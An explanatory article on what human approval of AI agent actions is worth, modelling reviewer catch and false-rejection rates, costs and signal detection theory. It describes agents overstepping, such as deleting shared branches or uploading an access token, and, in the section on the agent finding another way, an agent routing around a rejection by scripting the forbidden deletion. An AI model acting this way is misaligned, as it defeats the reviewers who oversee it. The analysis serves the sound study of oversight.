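# Fallible and correlated human reviewers: what human approval of AI agent actions is worth

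## Approval steps and the two ways a reviewer can be wrong

An AI agent is a software system, usually built on a large language model, that works through a task in many steps and acts on other systems. OpenAI's *A practical guide to building agents* defines agents as "systems that independently accomplish tasks on your behalf". The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), guidance from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), finds no consensus on a definition, but says agents generally plan, decide and act with some independence over several steps towards a user's goal. An agent differs from a plain chatbot mainly in its tools, which are functions the model can call, for example to run a command, change a customer record or send a text message. Because of these tools, a mistake can delete files or move money.

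Some of an AI agent's actions have effects that are hard to undo, so developers often add an approval step, where a proposed action waits until a person approves or rejects it. The reviewer can be wrong by approving a harmful action or by rejecting a sound one, and the value of the step depends on how often each happens.

### How an approval step works

A proposed action is a specific tool call with its details filled in. For example, the documentation for Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, shows a prompt asking whether to run the command `npm test`, with the description "Run the test suite". The user can approve the command, approve it and skip the question for similar commands in future, or refuse. A customer-service agent might propose to cancel order 123, an example from OpenAI's *Guardrails and human review*. An office assistant might propose to send an email draft exactly as written,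 an example from LangChain, which makes software for building agents. OpenAI's guide lists large refunds and payments among the actions that should go to a person until the agent has proved reliable.

The approval step works in much the same way in each case. In OpenAI's toolkit, instead of running the call, the program records an interruption and saves the task's state. The application then collects a decision, which can come seconds or days later, and the task resumes from the saved state.

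Systems often use simple rules to select which actions need a person's approval. Claude Code checks its "deny" rules first, then "ask", then "allow", and applies the first rule that matches. Commands that only read files mostly run without a prompt. IMDA describes an agent that needs approval only at critical steps, such as deleting a database or making a payment above a set amount. Other systems use a risk score. OpenAI suggests rating each tool low, medium or high risk based on whether it can write as well as read, whether its effects are reversible, which account permissions it needs and how much money is at stake. In *Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, 2026), each action of a coding agent gets a score from 0 to 100 and goes to a person if the score reaches a cut-off.

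The review threshold is the risk score above which an action goes to a person and below which it runs unreviewed. A plain rule works as a crude threshold that gives each action one of only two scores. At the lowest threshold a person reviews every action, and at the highest a person can only inspect the record afterwards.

An approved action runs. After a rejection, the agent usually tries something else, though this depends on the product. In Claude Code, if the reviewer answers "No" with a comment, the model receives the comment as the reason and continues working. A "No" without a comment in the main conversation stops the agent's turn. LangChain also lets the reviewer edit an action before it runs. An edit is best counted as a rejection, because the action the agent proposed never runs.

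### Four outcomes

An agent's principal is the person or organisation it works for. A proposed action is harmful if a fully informed principal would not want it carried out, and sound otherwise. An action can be harmful without malice. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* lists cases from the company's incident log. One agent misread an instruction and deleted remote branches, which are shared lines of work in a code repository. Another uploaded an engineer's access token to an internal computing cluster. In a third case, a user wrote "cancel my job", and the agent tried to delete the job with the most similar name, which could have belonged to someone else.

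The definition refers to a fully informed principal because actual reviewers disagree about what counts as risky. Turan had a language model label 125 coding actions in three roles: cautious, pragmatic and strict about compliance. The pragmatic role labelled 87 of the actions safe, and the cautious role labelled 45 safe. Agreement among the three roles was moderate, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.52 (1 is complete agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance). Role-playing models are a weak substitute for people, and Turan deliberately filled the set with hard cases. Still, two sensible engineers would plausibly disagree about an action such as deploying to a test server, and for actions like that the label depends on how much risk the principal accepts.

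Suppose a reviewer sees 10,000 proposed actions, 10 of which are harmful. The reviewer rejects 6 of the harmful actions and 200 of the harmless ones. These numbers are invented.

| | Rejected | Approved | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 6 (harm prevented) | 4 (harm goes ahead) | 10 |
| Sound | 200 (useful work blocked) | 9,790 (useful work goes ahead) | 9,990 |
| Total | 206 | 9,794 | 10,000 |

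Four rates describe the same table.

| Rate | Symbol | Meaning | In the example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base rate | p | share of harmful actions among those the reviewer sees | 10 / 10,000 = 0.1% |
| Catch rate | h | share of harmful actions that the reviewer rejects | 6 / 10 = 60% |
| False-approval rate | 1 − h | share of harmful actions that the reviewer approves | 4 / 10 = 40% |
| False-rejection rate | f | share of sound actions that the reviewer rejects | 200 / 9,990 ≈ 2% |

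The catch rate and the false-approval rate are shares of the harmful actions only, and the false-rejection rate is a share of the sound actions only. When sound actions far outnumber harmful ones, a reviewer with a false-rejection rate of just 2% can still be wrong in 200 of 206 rejections.

Neither error rate means much without the other, because a change that lowers one can raise the other. Anthropic reports both for an automated classifier that stands in for the human approver in Claude Code. Its fast first stage let through 6.6% of 52 real actions in which an agent had overstepped, and it blocked 8.5% of 10,000 ordinary actions. Adding a slower second stage cut the share of ordinary actions blocked to 0.4% but raised the share of overstepping actions let through to 17%.

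The table does not include actions below the review threshold. Suppose the agent also took 40,000 low-scoring actions that ran unreviewed, and 5 of them were harmful. The reviewer's catch rate is still 60%, because it counts only actions sent for review, but the threshold and the reviewer together stopped 6 of 15 harmful actions, or 40%. Even a careful reviewer cannot stop harmful actions that the threshold lets through without review.

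L is the loss from a harmful action that is carried out, D is the cost of rejecting a sound one, and c is the cost of one review, all in the same unit, such as dollars. In the example, the total cost is 4L + 200D + 10,000c with review and 10L without it, so review lowers the total cost only if 6L is greater than 200D + 10,000c.

D depends partly on how the system is designed. In Claude Code's auto mode, where the classifier does the approving, Anthropic says a wrongly blocked action leads to a single retry, after which the agent usually finds another route. A bare "No" that halts an agent for the night is much worse for its user. L also varies from action to action. Turan assigns a penalty of 50 units for letting through an action that should never run, 5 for letting through one that merely needed approval, and 1 for sending a safe action to a person. The last penalty is for asking, so it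 is closer to c than to D. With these figures, which Turan chose rather than measured, escalating almost everything gives the lowest total penalty. Turan acknowledges that the 50-to-1 ratio drives this result.

### Accuracy, catch rate and approval share

People who discuss reviewers often confuse three percentages. Accuracy is the share of all decisions that are right. The catch rate is the share of harmful actions that the reviewer catches. The approval share is the share of requests that the reviewer approves, rightly or wrongly. The reviewer in the example is right 6 + 9,790 = 9,796 times in 10,000, which is an accuracy of 97.96%.

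A second reviewer approves every request without reading it. If 10 of 10,000 actions are harmful, this reviewer is right about the 9,990 sound ones and wrong about the 10 harmful ones, which is 99.9% accuracy.

| Reviewer | Accuracy | Catch rate | Approval share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rejects 6 harmful and 200 sound actions | 97.96% | 60% | 97.94% |
| Approves everything | 99.9% | 0% | 100% |
| Never errs | 100% | 100% | 99.9% |

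By accuracy, the reviewer who prevented six harms comes last. By approval share, the reviewer who never errs is almost indistinguishable from the one who never looks. The formulas show why:

accuracy = ph + (1 − p)(1 − f)

approval share = p(1 − h) + (1 − p)(1 − f)

In both figures, the catch rate h is multiplied by p. When p is 0.001, raising h from 0 to 1 changes either figure by only a tenth of a percentage point. The rest of each figure depends almost entirely on the false-rejection rate.

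So the catch rate, h, can't be calculated from a log of approvals and rejections alone. Anthropic reported an approval rate of 93% for Claude Code's prompts, and later 97% in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), but to measure the catch rate it had to show paid testers a planted dangerous command, which 13.6% of them rejected. IMDA recommends that organisations monitor how often reviewers override the agent and how fast they respond. Those records are easy to keep and may show that a reviewer has stopped reading. But a flawless reviewer would also have an override rate close to zero if harmful actions were rare enough. Measuring h requires a set of actions already known to be harmful, either from planted tests or from a later audit that includes approved actions.

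A formal model can contain the same confusion. *Cost-Aware Post-Hoc Deferral Under Calibration and Shift* (2026), which works out when an automated classifier should hand a case to a person, gives the reviewer a single accuracy and assumes that errors are equally likely whatever the true answer is. Under that assumption, a reviewer with 98% accuracy also has a 98% catch rate. The first reviewer in the table has an accuracy of about 98% but a catch rate of 60%, and so would let through about twenty times as many harmful actions as the assumption implies. The simplification does little damage when the two kinds of case are about equally common, but harmful and harmless agent actions probably occur at very different rates.

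### Three ways the perfect-reviewer assumption fails

The simplest case for approval steps sets h to 1 and f to 0. *Act or Escalate?* (2026) has a model of this sort, in which an agent either acts on its own prediction or hands the decision to a person, who is assumed to be always right. Handing over costs only the person's labour, and acting wrongly costs more. If a wrong action costs 20 times as much as asking, the agent should ask whenever it is less than 95% sure. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) adds a term for errors that remain after review. If 10% of reviewed items are still wrong, the cut-off in the same example drops from 95% to 85%, because review does not improve the odds for an item that is already 90% likely to be right.

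Doubts about human checks on automation predate language models. In *Ironies of Automation*, Bainbridge (1983) observed that engineers install automatic control in process plants because it outperforms the operator, then ask the operator to check that it is working. Citing experiments on vigilance, Bainbridge argued that even a highly motivated person cannot keep their attention on a source where very little happens for more than about half an hour, and called the monitor's job "an impossible task". An approval prompt interrupts the reviewer, much as an alarm would, but in the example above 9,990 of the prompts are false alarms.

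Independent error is the mildest kind of reviewer error. The reviewer misses some harmful actions and rejects some sound ones, but the misses are unrelated to whatever misled the agent. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) reports user studies in which participants who read through an agent's steps overlooked small errors with large effects. A redesigned display helped them find errors faster and made them more confident, but did not meaningfully improve their accuracy. If such misses are independent, a catch rate measured on a fair sample of harmful actions also applies to the harmful actions the agent proposes.

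Errors that the reviewer shares with the agent are worse. An agent may treat a shared database as a test copy because its name suggests one, and a reviewer who reads the same name in the prompt may well conclude the same. Such errors are correlated, meaning that the agent and the reviewer are wrong on the same cases more often than chance would predict. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output instead of checking it, adds to this correlation. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) reports a pattern consistent with this, though the study did not set out to measure correlation. Its 36 participants ran tests and inspected output while overseeing a coding agent, but none of these checks was the kind that could reveal a silent defect. Their confidence hardly varied between tasks, although their success at finding defects varied a lot. The practical danger is that testing reviewers on the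 wrong cases can overestimate how much they catch. A reviewer who catches 60% of crude planted commands might catch only 30% of the agent's own plausible mistakes, so 7 of every 10 harmful actions would go through instead of the 4 the test predicted.

Finally, h and f may not be fixed numbers, because accuracy can change with the volume of requests and with the base rate. Turan models a reviewer who is fully reliable for a set number of reviews, 25 in one version, and then loses two percentage points of reliability with each further request, reaching 50% at the fiftieth and never falling below 20%. The curve is an assumption, though the catch rate of Anthropic's testers did fall, from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. A low base rate may also reduce accuracy on its own, since a person who has seen only sound actions has little reason to expect a harmful one.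 Lowering the threshold sends the reviewer more requests, and if the risk score is any good, most of the additional ones are sound. That raises the volume and lowers the base rate, so the catch rate that the designer assumed when choosing the threshold may no longer hold.

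## What one human check is worth

In the invented example of 10,000 actions, review saves 6L and costs 200D + 10,000c. Dividing by the number of actions gives the average value of a single check:

V = p·h·L − (1 − p)·f·D − c

V is the principal's average loss per action without review minus the average loss with review. Without review, the principal loses L on a share p of the actions, or pL on average. With review, the principal spends c on every action, loses L on the share p(1 − h) that are harmful but approved, and loses D on the share (1 − p)f that are sound but rejected. The formula holds h fixed, although in practice h depends on how many requests the reviewer gets.

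For a perfect reviewer, h is 1 and f is 0, so V simplifies to pL − c. A real reviewer is worth p(1 − h)L + (1 − p)fD less. The first term is the harm that gets through, and the second is the good work that gets blocked.

In the running example, one action in a thousand is harmful (p = 0.1%), and the illustrative costs are L = 10,000, D = 20 and c = 1. If these are in dollars, c is the cost of about a minute of a well-paid person's time, D is the cost of twenty minutes of lost work, and L is the cost of a bad but survivable accident.

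| Reviewer | Harm averted | Sound work blocked | Cost of review | V |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect (h = 100%, f = 0) | 10.00 | 0 | 1.00 | +9.00 |
| Strong (h = 90%, f = 3%) | 9.00 | 0.60 | 1.00 | +7.40 |
| Weak (h = 13.6%, f = 3%) | 1.36 | 0.60 | 1.00 | −0.24 |
| Approves everything | 0 | 0 | 1.00 | −1.00 |

The strong reviewer is hypothetical. The weak reviewer has the same 13.6% catch rate as Anthropic's testers and rejects 3% of sound actions (f). The 3% comes from Claude Code users, who reject that share of all permission requests. When harmful requests are rare, nearly all requests are sound, so the overall rejection rate is close to f.

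Over 10,000 actions, a designer who assumes a perfect reviewer expects to save 90,000. With the weak reviewer, the principal is about 2,400 worse off than with no review, and between 8 and 9 of the 10 harmful actions still go ahead.

### Break-even points

Setting V to zero and solving for p gives the base rate at which a check just pays for itself:

p* = (c + fD) / (hL + fD)

For a perfect reviewer this is c/L, or one harmful action in 10,000. The strong reviewer needs about one in 5,600, and the weak reviewer one in 850. Solving for h instead gives the lowest catch rate that pays at a known base rate:

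h* = (c + (1 − p)fD) / (pL)

In the running example, h* is about 16%, and the weak reviewer falls just short of it. If harmful actions were half as common, h* would double to 32%. If only one action in 10,000 were harmful, h* would be 160%, so no reviewer who rejects 3% of sound actions would be worth using, even one who caught every harmful action.

Modest changes in the assumptions would turn the weak reviewer's small loss into a gain. V would be positive if L were above roughly 11,800, or if the reviewer rejected fewer than 1.8% of sound actions. The strong reviewer could reject 40% of sound actions and still break even.

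A developer who can't estimate L can calculate the break-even L and ask whether the real loss is likely to be larger. *How Do Agent Harnesses Create Value?* (2026) does this for software that checks an agent's work before releasing it. It compares the extra running cost with the verified completions gained and false passes avoided, then solves for the loss per false pass at which the checking breaks even.

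The base rate is harder to judge by intuition. *A Review of Human-Automation Interaction Failures and Lessons Learned* (Sheridan and Nadler, 2006) notes that people tend to treat very small probabilities as the same, even when they differ by orders of magnitude. The harm-averted term is proportional to p, so a designer who guesses one in a thousand when the truth is one in ten thousand overestimates that term tenfold. The strong reviewer would then be worth −0.70 per action, not the estimated +7.40.

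Comparing expected harm with the cost of a review is unreliable when the reviewer is weak. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) models the share of actions an agent should take without approval as a function of the ratio of harm per unreviewed action to review cost, and of how fast errors spread through later actions. In the model, once the harm exceeds the review cost, the best share is zero and a person should review everything. The running example easily meets that condition, with a ratio of 10 to 1. But with the weak reviewer, a check is worthwhile only if the expected harm is nearly 12 times the review cost. Spreading errors would strengthen the case for review by raising L, but they would also raise L for the harmful actions that the reviewer approves.

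### Running, reviewing or blocking

V compares review with letting an action run. A developer can also block every action of a given type, which needs no reviewer but loses D for each sound action blocked. When harmful actions are common enough, blocking is the better baseline for judging review.

Suppose 1% of some type of action is harmful, with the other figures unchanged. The weak reviewer now looks useful, at about +12 per action. Blocking all of them is worth about +80, because it averts a loss of 100 at a price of just under 20. Review beats blocking only while p is below

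((1 − f)D − c) / ((1 − h)L + (1 − f)D)

Together with p*, this gives the range of base rates in which a person is worth asking.

| Reviewer | Let it run if p is below | Block it if p is above |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 0.01% | 95% |
| Strong | 0.018% | 1.8% |
| Weak | 0.118% | 0.21% |

A perfect reviewer is worth asking at almost any base rate of harmful actions. The strong reviewer is worth asking only up to a base rate of 1.8%, because above that level even a 10% chance of missing a harmful action means a greater expected loss than blocking everything and giving up the sound actions. The weak reviewer is worth asking only in a tiny range of base rates. A reviewer has no such range unless h − f is greater than c/L + c/D, about 5 percentage points here. For a reviewer who catches 5% of harmful actions and rejects 3% of sound ones, roughly the performance of Anthropic's testers late in a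 session, running or blocking the action without asking is better at every base rate.

Muric and Minton (2026), in *A Framework for Optimizing Human-Machine Interaction in Classification Systems*, use the same three-way split. Their system accepts cases above an upper score, rejects cases below a lower one, and sends the rest to a human reviewer, whom they assume to be perfect. They make this assumption to keep reviewer error from obscuring the effects of the thresholds and the review budget, and they leave imperfect reviewers to future work. In their simulations, more review keeps improving results, though by smaller and smaller amounts. This could not hold for a fallible reviewer, because someone who is wrong on 5% of cases would make results worse on cases where a well-calibrated classifier is more than 95% sure.

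### Choosing between a person and an automatic detector

Sheridan and Parasuraman (2000), in *Human versus automation in responding to failures*, set out an expected-value criterion for deciding whether a person or a machine should detect failures. It needs the miss and false-alarm rates of both, the prior probability of a failure, and the costs and benefits of right and wrong decisions. In the symbols used here, let Δh be the person's catch rate minus the detector's, and Δf the person's false-rejection rate minus the detector's. The person is the better choice if

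p·L·Δh > (1 − p)·D·Δf

The person and the detector may also differ in cost per review. Adding the difference, Δc (the person's cost minus the detector's), to the right-hand side accounts for this.

Anthropic's two-stage classifier has a catch rate of 83% and a false-rejection rate of 0.4%. The strong reviewer's catch rate is 7 percentage points higher (Δh), and their false-rejection rate is 2.6 points higher (Δf). The higher catch rate is worth 0.70 per action and the extra false rejections cost 0.52, so the reviewer is slightly better on accuracy alone. But each human review also costs 1, so if the classifier costs almost nothing, it is better by about 0.82 per action. The reviewer would be better if L were above roughly 21,700.

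The result is fragile because the classifier's catch rate comes from only 52 actions, of which it missed about 9. With two fewer misses, it would have won on accuracy alone. Against the weak reviewer, the classifier wins for any L, D and p because it has a higher catch rate and a lower false-rejection rate. This comparison also calls for caution because the testers and the classifier judged different actions.

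The criterion also leaves out time. In *Automation and Human Performance in Aviation*, Parasuraman and Byrne (2002) point out that it considers only the accuracy of decisions. They describe a related analysis by Inagaki (1999) for emergencies such as an engine failure just before takeoff, in which the automation takes control when a person cannot respond effectively in the time available. An approval step usually has no such deadline, because the action waits, but the delay still causes some loss. If time in the queue adds a loss of 5 units per request, c rises from 1 to 6 and the strong reviewer's value drops from 7.40 to 2.40.

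### When an agent should ask

So far the developer has decided which actions go to a person. In *Act or Escalate?* the agent decides, by comparing its own chance of being right, here called q, with a threshold. Acting on a wrong prediction costs c_w, and asking costs c_l, the person's labour. The expected cost of acting is (1 − q)c_w, so the agent should ask whenever c_l is smaller than that, which means whenever

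q < 1 − c_l/c_w

The person is never wrong in this model because the paper defines the right answer as the person's own preference. That definition makes sense for one of the paper's test tasks, where an agent guesses which of two films a user would rate more highly. It fits less well for another, where the agent predicts whether a hotel guest will cancel, because a hotel manager could easily get that wrong.

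Now let the person be right with probability a. Asking costs c_l plus (1 − a)c_w for the person's own errors, and the rule becomes

q < a − c_l/c_w

If a wrong answer is four times as bad as a question, the agent should ask an infallible person when it is less than 75% sure, and a person who is right 90% of the time when it is less than 65% sure. An agent that is 70% sure should therefore ask the infallible person but not the fallible one. With c_l at 1, the expected loss is 1.4 from asking the fallible person and 1.2 from acting without asking. On a yes-or-no question, a well-calibrated agent is always at least 50% sure of its preferred answer, so a person who is right 75% of the time or less is never worth asking here.

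*Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* makes the same correction. It also proves that if the corrected threshold is zero or below, review never lowers the expected loss, no matter how unreliable the machine is.

The correction also affects how to judge agents. *Act or Escalate?* tested eight language models and estimated the confidence level at which each switched from asking to acting. Qwen3.5-9B and GPT-5-mini switched at around 54%. If the person is infallible, the correct threshold is 75%, and both models act far too readily. If the person is right only 80% of the time, the correct threshold is 55%, and both models are about right. *Act or Escalate?* also fine-tuned Qwen3.5-9B to work out the expected costs before deciding, and the model then followed the infallible-person rule almost perfectly, even on a task it had not trained on. A developer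 who copies this method should train the agent on the corrected rule, or it will reliably ask too often.

The corrected rule is a special case of V. If D equals L, h equals a and f equals 1 − a, then V is positive exactly when q is below a − c/L. The rule therefore treats a wrong "no" as being as bad as a wrong "yes". This is reasonable when an agent hands over a whole decision, such as whether to approve a loan. In an approval step, a wrong rejection usually does much less damage than a harmful action, so the full formula, with separate h, f, L and D, is the better guide.

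*Cost-Aware Post-Hoc Deferral Under Calibration and Shift* describes a test with real data and a simulated, fallible reviewer. A classifier predicts whether water in the Columbia River will be warm enough to harm salmon. The penalty is 100 units for missing a dangerous day, 3 for a false alarm and 1 for a review. When the reviewer is right 70% of the time, a rule designed for a perfect reviewer sends 44.0% of days for review, with an average penalty of 1.99 per day. A rule that uses the reviewer's true accuracy sends 36.8%, with an average penalty of 1.56.

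Even with that daily loss, review does better than leaving the classifier alone, which loses about 2.6 per day by the paper's figures, although review lowers overall accuracy from 92.7% to 84.2%. The reviewer adds many errors, but misses are so harmful that catching a few of them more than makes up for it. Making the classifier quicker to predict danger, with no reviewer, does better than either option, with a loss of 0.60 per day. As with blocking, a poor reviewer can look worthwhile only because the alternative is a badly set machine.

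### When the agent finds another way

In the formula, each correct rejection averts the whole loss L. But an agent that still has the same goal may try again. For example, an agent told not to delete a folder might write a script that empties the folder. If the harm happens anyway after a share r of correct rejections, the first term of V becomes p·h·(1 − r)·L.

When the reviewer is strong, an agent that bypasses rejections rarely makes V negative. In the running example, V stays positive until the agent bypasses 82% of correct rejections. For a reviewer with a catch rate of 20%, only just above break-even, V falls below zero once the agent bypasses a fifth of them.

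If the second attempt also goes to a person, and the reviewer judges each attempt afresh, the harm goes ahead unless the reviewer rejects every version. Over three attempts, a catch rate of 90% per request falls to 73% for the harm as a whole, and a catch rate of 13.6% falls to about 0.25%. If the second attempt falls below the review threshold, even a perfect reviewer can't stop it. A reviewer can reduce both problems by giving a reason for the rejection that applies to the result as well as the particular command, or by ending the task.

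The same persistence makes wrong rejections less harmful. If it lowers D from 20 to 5, the weak reviewer's value rises from −0.24 to +0.21. If the agent also bypasses one in five correct rejections, the value falls to −0.06. So a developer who makes an agent better at recovering from rejections should measure what it does after correct rejections as well as wrong ones.

### Value the formula leaves out

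A check can have effects beyond the action under review. If these are worth W per action, the check is worth doing when V + W is positive. W must exceed 0.24 for the weak reviewer and 1.00 for someone who approves everything. Anyone who defends a weak check on these grounds should be able to say what those effects are.

One candidate is deterrence. People may give an agent fewer reckless instructions if they know a colleague will see what it does. An agent may also propose fewer harmful actions if its training penalised rejected ones. Each harmful action deterred saves the full 10,000, so the weak reviewer would break even by deterring about one for every 40 that still occur. Deterrence could therefore easily turn the check's net loss into a gain. But a check that rejects 13.6% of harmful actions may not deter much once people notice how rarely it stops anything. Deterrence is also hard to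 see in the logs, because it lowers p among the actions that reach the reviewer, which makes the check look less useful.

Accountability is a more doubtful benefit. With a named approver, an organisation knows whom to ask after an accident, and a regulator or customer who would otherwise refuse may let the agent act. That permission could be worth far more than 0.24 per action. But moving the blame for a loss from a company to an employee does not make the loss smaller. Sheridan and Nadler, who reviewed 37 accidents involving people and automation, caution against being too quick to blame the operator closest to an apparent error. They also describe a culture of blame in air traffic control that made controllers reluctant to report their own or their colleagues' mistakes. An approval step used mainly to assign fault could have the same effect, and then W would be negative.

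Developers can also learn from review what the agent does. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* recommends recording four outcomes separately: machine errors the reviewer corrected, machine errors the reviewer accepted, correct outputs the reviewer changed, and ambiguous cases passed on for a further decision. These records let a developer estimate h and f and fix common faults, which lowers p for every later action. This benefit is largest for a new agent and shrinks as the developer learns, so it can justify otherwise unjustified checks for a while, but probably not permanently.

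A developer also needs more checks from a weak reviewer to learn how often an agent's actions are harmful. If a perfect reviewer finds no harmful action among 3,000 independent ones, the developer can be about 95% confident that fewer than 0.1% of the agent's actions are harmful. A reviewer who catches 13.6% of harmful actions would have to find none in about 22,000 actions to support the same conclusion. If the developer is checking mainly to learn about the agent, a careful audit of a few thousand randomly chosen past actions will usually reveal more than a hurried look at every new one, and the agent does not have to wait for it.

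## Telling a reviewer's skill from their readiness to reject

h and f are separate numbers in the value formula, but a reviewer can change both by becoming more suspicious. Someone who starts rejecting every command that looks slightly odd will catch more harmful actions and block more sound ones, without getting better at telling them apart. Signal detection theory, which statisticians and psychologists developed in the early 1950s, separates a reviewer's skill from their readiness to reject.

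### How impressions become catch rates

In the theory, each proposed action gives the reviewer an impression of danger, represented by a number. The impression is noisy, so a routine command sometimes looks alarming and a harmful one sometimes looks routine. For sound actions, the impressions follow a normal distribution (a bell curve) with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Harmful actions look more dangerous on average, so their impressions follow the same curve shifted up by a distance d′ ("d prime"), which is the reviewer's sensitivity. The reviewer rejects an action if the impression is above a cut-off k, called the criterion.

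The false-rejection rate is the share of the sound curve above k, and the catch rate is the share of the harmful curve above k:

f = Φ(−k)

h = Φ(d′ − k)

Here Φ(x) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below x. The function z reverses this and turns a share into a position on the scale, so z(50%) is 0 and z(3%) is −1.88. Subtracting one rate from the other on this scale cancels the criterion:

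d′ = z(h) − z(f)

The weak reviewer in the running example catches 13.6% of harmful actions and rejects 3% of sound ones, so d′ is −1.10 + 1.88, or 0.78. The strong reviewer, who catches 90% with the same false-rejection rate, has a d′ of 3.16. If shown a harmful action and a sound one side by side, the weak reviewer would pick out the harmful one about 71% of the time and the strong reviewer about 99%.

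A reviewer's receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots h on the vertical axis against f on the horizontal axis as the criterion varies. As the criterion falls, the reviewer moves along the curve from the bottom left, where they approve everything, to the top right, where they reject everything. With a d′ of 0, the curve is a straight diagonal, because the reviewer rejects harmful and sound actions at the same rate. A higher d′ bends the curve towards the top left, where a reviewer would reject every harmful action and no sound ones. The table shows two reviewers at different points on their curves, with V calculated as before (p = 0.1%, L = 10,000, D = 20, c = 1).

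| f | h if d′ = 0.78 | V | h if d′ = 2 | V |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 6% | −0.59 | 37% | +2.52 |
| 3% | 13.6% | −0.24 | 55% | +3.87 |
| 10% | 31% | +0.09 | 76% | +4.64 |
| 30% | 60% | −0.98 | 93% | +2.31 |
| 50% | 78% | −3.16 | 98% | −1.22 |

### The best criterion

Suppose an action gives the reviewer an impression x. The likelihood ratio is the number of times more often harmful actions produce that impression than sound actions do. Before the reviewer looks, the odds that the action is harmful are p/(1 − p). After the reviewer looks, Bayes' rule multiplies those odds by the likelihood ratio. Approving a harmful action loses L and rejecting a sound one loses D, so rejecting has the lower expected loss when

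likelihood ratio > ((1 − p)/p) × (D/L)

The cost of the review, c, does not appear in the rule because the reviewer has already incurred it. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026), a paper on testing how well people check AI-assisted work, gives a more detailed form of the same rule. It replaces D with the cost of a false alarm plus the value of correctly leaving a sound item alone, and L with the cost of a miss plus the value of a catch.

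The first factor, (1 − p)/p, is 999 in the running example. It strongly favours approval, because almost any alarming impression is more likely to come from one of the many sound actions than from a harmful one. The second factor, D/L, is 1/500 and favours rejection. Their product is about 2, so a rational reviewer should reject any action whose impression is at least twice as common among harmful actions as among sound ones. Such an action can have only a 0.2% chance of being harmful.

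With normal curves, the best cut-off is

k = d′/2 + ln(β)/d′

where β is the right-hand side of the rule. The first term is the midpoint between the two curves. The second is a shift away from it, and dividing by d′ makes the shift larger for a less skilled reviewer. If only one action in 10,000 were harmful, β would be 20. The weak reviewer should then approve practically everything, while a reviewer with a d′ of 2 should still reject enough to catch 31% of harmful actions. If instead L doubled to 20,000 at the original base rate, the two factors would cancel. The weak reviewer should then reject 35% of sound actions in order to catch 65% of harmful ones. Real reviewers also change their criterion when harm is rare, though not necessarily to the best one.

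### What strictness and skill are each worth

The weak reviewer's cut-off is 1.88, where the likelihood ratio is about 3.2. This is a little too lenient, as if the loss from a harmful action were about 6,200 instead of 10,000. Lowering the cut-off to its best value, 1.28, raises the catch rate to 31%, the false-rejection rate to 10% and V from −0.24 to +0.09.

So persuading the reviewer to be stricter gains 0.33 per action, and the benefits of review then barely outweigh its drawbacks. Over 10,000 actions, the reviewer would reject about 1,000 sound actions to stop three harmful ones, and few people would keep that up for long. A warning could also easily make the reviewer too strict. If it led them to reject 30% of sound actions, V would fall to −0.98, about as bad as approving everything.

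Raising d′ to 2 does far more. If the reviewer keeps the same cut-off, f stays at 3%, h rises to 55% and V rises to +3.87. With the best cut-off for that d′, h is 74%, f is 9% and V is +4.65. In the running example, no cut-off makes review worthwhile if d′ is below about 0.76. The strong reviewer, with a d′ of 3.16, is already so close to the best cut-off that moving to it would add only about 0.02 to V.

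This comparison combines the catch rate of Anthropic's testers with the false-rejection rate of ordinary users, and the testers' own false-rejection rate could be quite different. If the testers rejected 10% of sound commands, their d′ was only 0.18. If they rejected 1%, it was 1.23, and they were much too lenient for their skill. In that case V would be +0.16, and the best criterion would raise it to +1.81, so urging them to be stricter would be well worth doing. A developer deciding between warning reviewers and training them needs h and f measured on the same people doing the same task.

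The testers' catch rate, h, fell from about 17% to about 5% over a session, which is also hard to interpret without their own f. If f stayed at 3%, d′ fell from 0.93 to 0.24. But h would have fallen just as much if the testers' skill stayed the same and they became more lenient, with f dropping from 3% to about 0.5%.

### What changes sensitivity and what changes the criterion

Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, applied signal detection theory to people who oversee AI. They describe the reviewer's job as detecting errors, which can be inaccurate or unfair outputs. Sensitivity is how well the person detects errors, and response bias is the person's tendency to report an error given the evidence they perceive. They group what affects both into features of the task, the AI system and the person.

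Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, describe similar influences in more detail, including the time an organisation allows, the interface design, and the overseer's knowledge and motivation. Some of these should mostly affect d′ in an approval step. A reviewer with ten seconds cannot open the script a command will run, and one who does not know the codebase may not recognise a production database. Others should mostly affect the criterion. A reviewer whose manager complains about delays will need more evidence before rejecting, and one who took the blame for the last accident will need less.

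Some changes could plausibly affect either skill or readiness to reject. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), which studies language models as overseers, describes two ways a long account of the steps behind a recommendation might influence a verdict. The account could make errors harder to notice, which lowers d′, or give the overseer more to doubt, which shifts the criterion towards rejection. A single accuracy figure cannot distinguish these effects, but a designer would want to respond to them in opposite ways.

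Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) argue in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* that an overseer is effective only with enough knowledge of the situation, self-control, fitting intentions and the causal power to make a difference. Knowledge mostly affects d′, and intentions mostly affect the criterion. Neither number measures causal power, and even a reviewer with a high d′ has none if the agent can bypass their rejections.

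### Experiments on people using AI advice

*Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (Benk and Miller, 2026) measured both quantities in 290 people in Britain. Participants judged whether a particular theme was present among 16 words. One group worked alone. Three groups received a recommendation from an AI that was right 70% of the time. One of these received only the recommendation, another also received an explanation, and the third also had tools for exploring other interpretations. A fifth group could explore the evidence but received no recommendation.

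Accuracy and d′ did not differ significantly between the groups, but the criterion did. Benk and Miller measured it from the midpoint between the two curves. Compared with people working alone, participants needed less evidence to say that a theme was present if they received only a recommendation (a shift of 0.19), a recommendation with exploratory tools (0.21) or a recommendation with an explanation (0.34). The group without a recommendation did not differ significantly from people working alone. Participants who knew more about the task had a higher d′, but their criterion was no different. Benk and Miller conclude that experts are just as susceptible to the shift, though the participants were lay people solving word puzzles.

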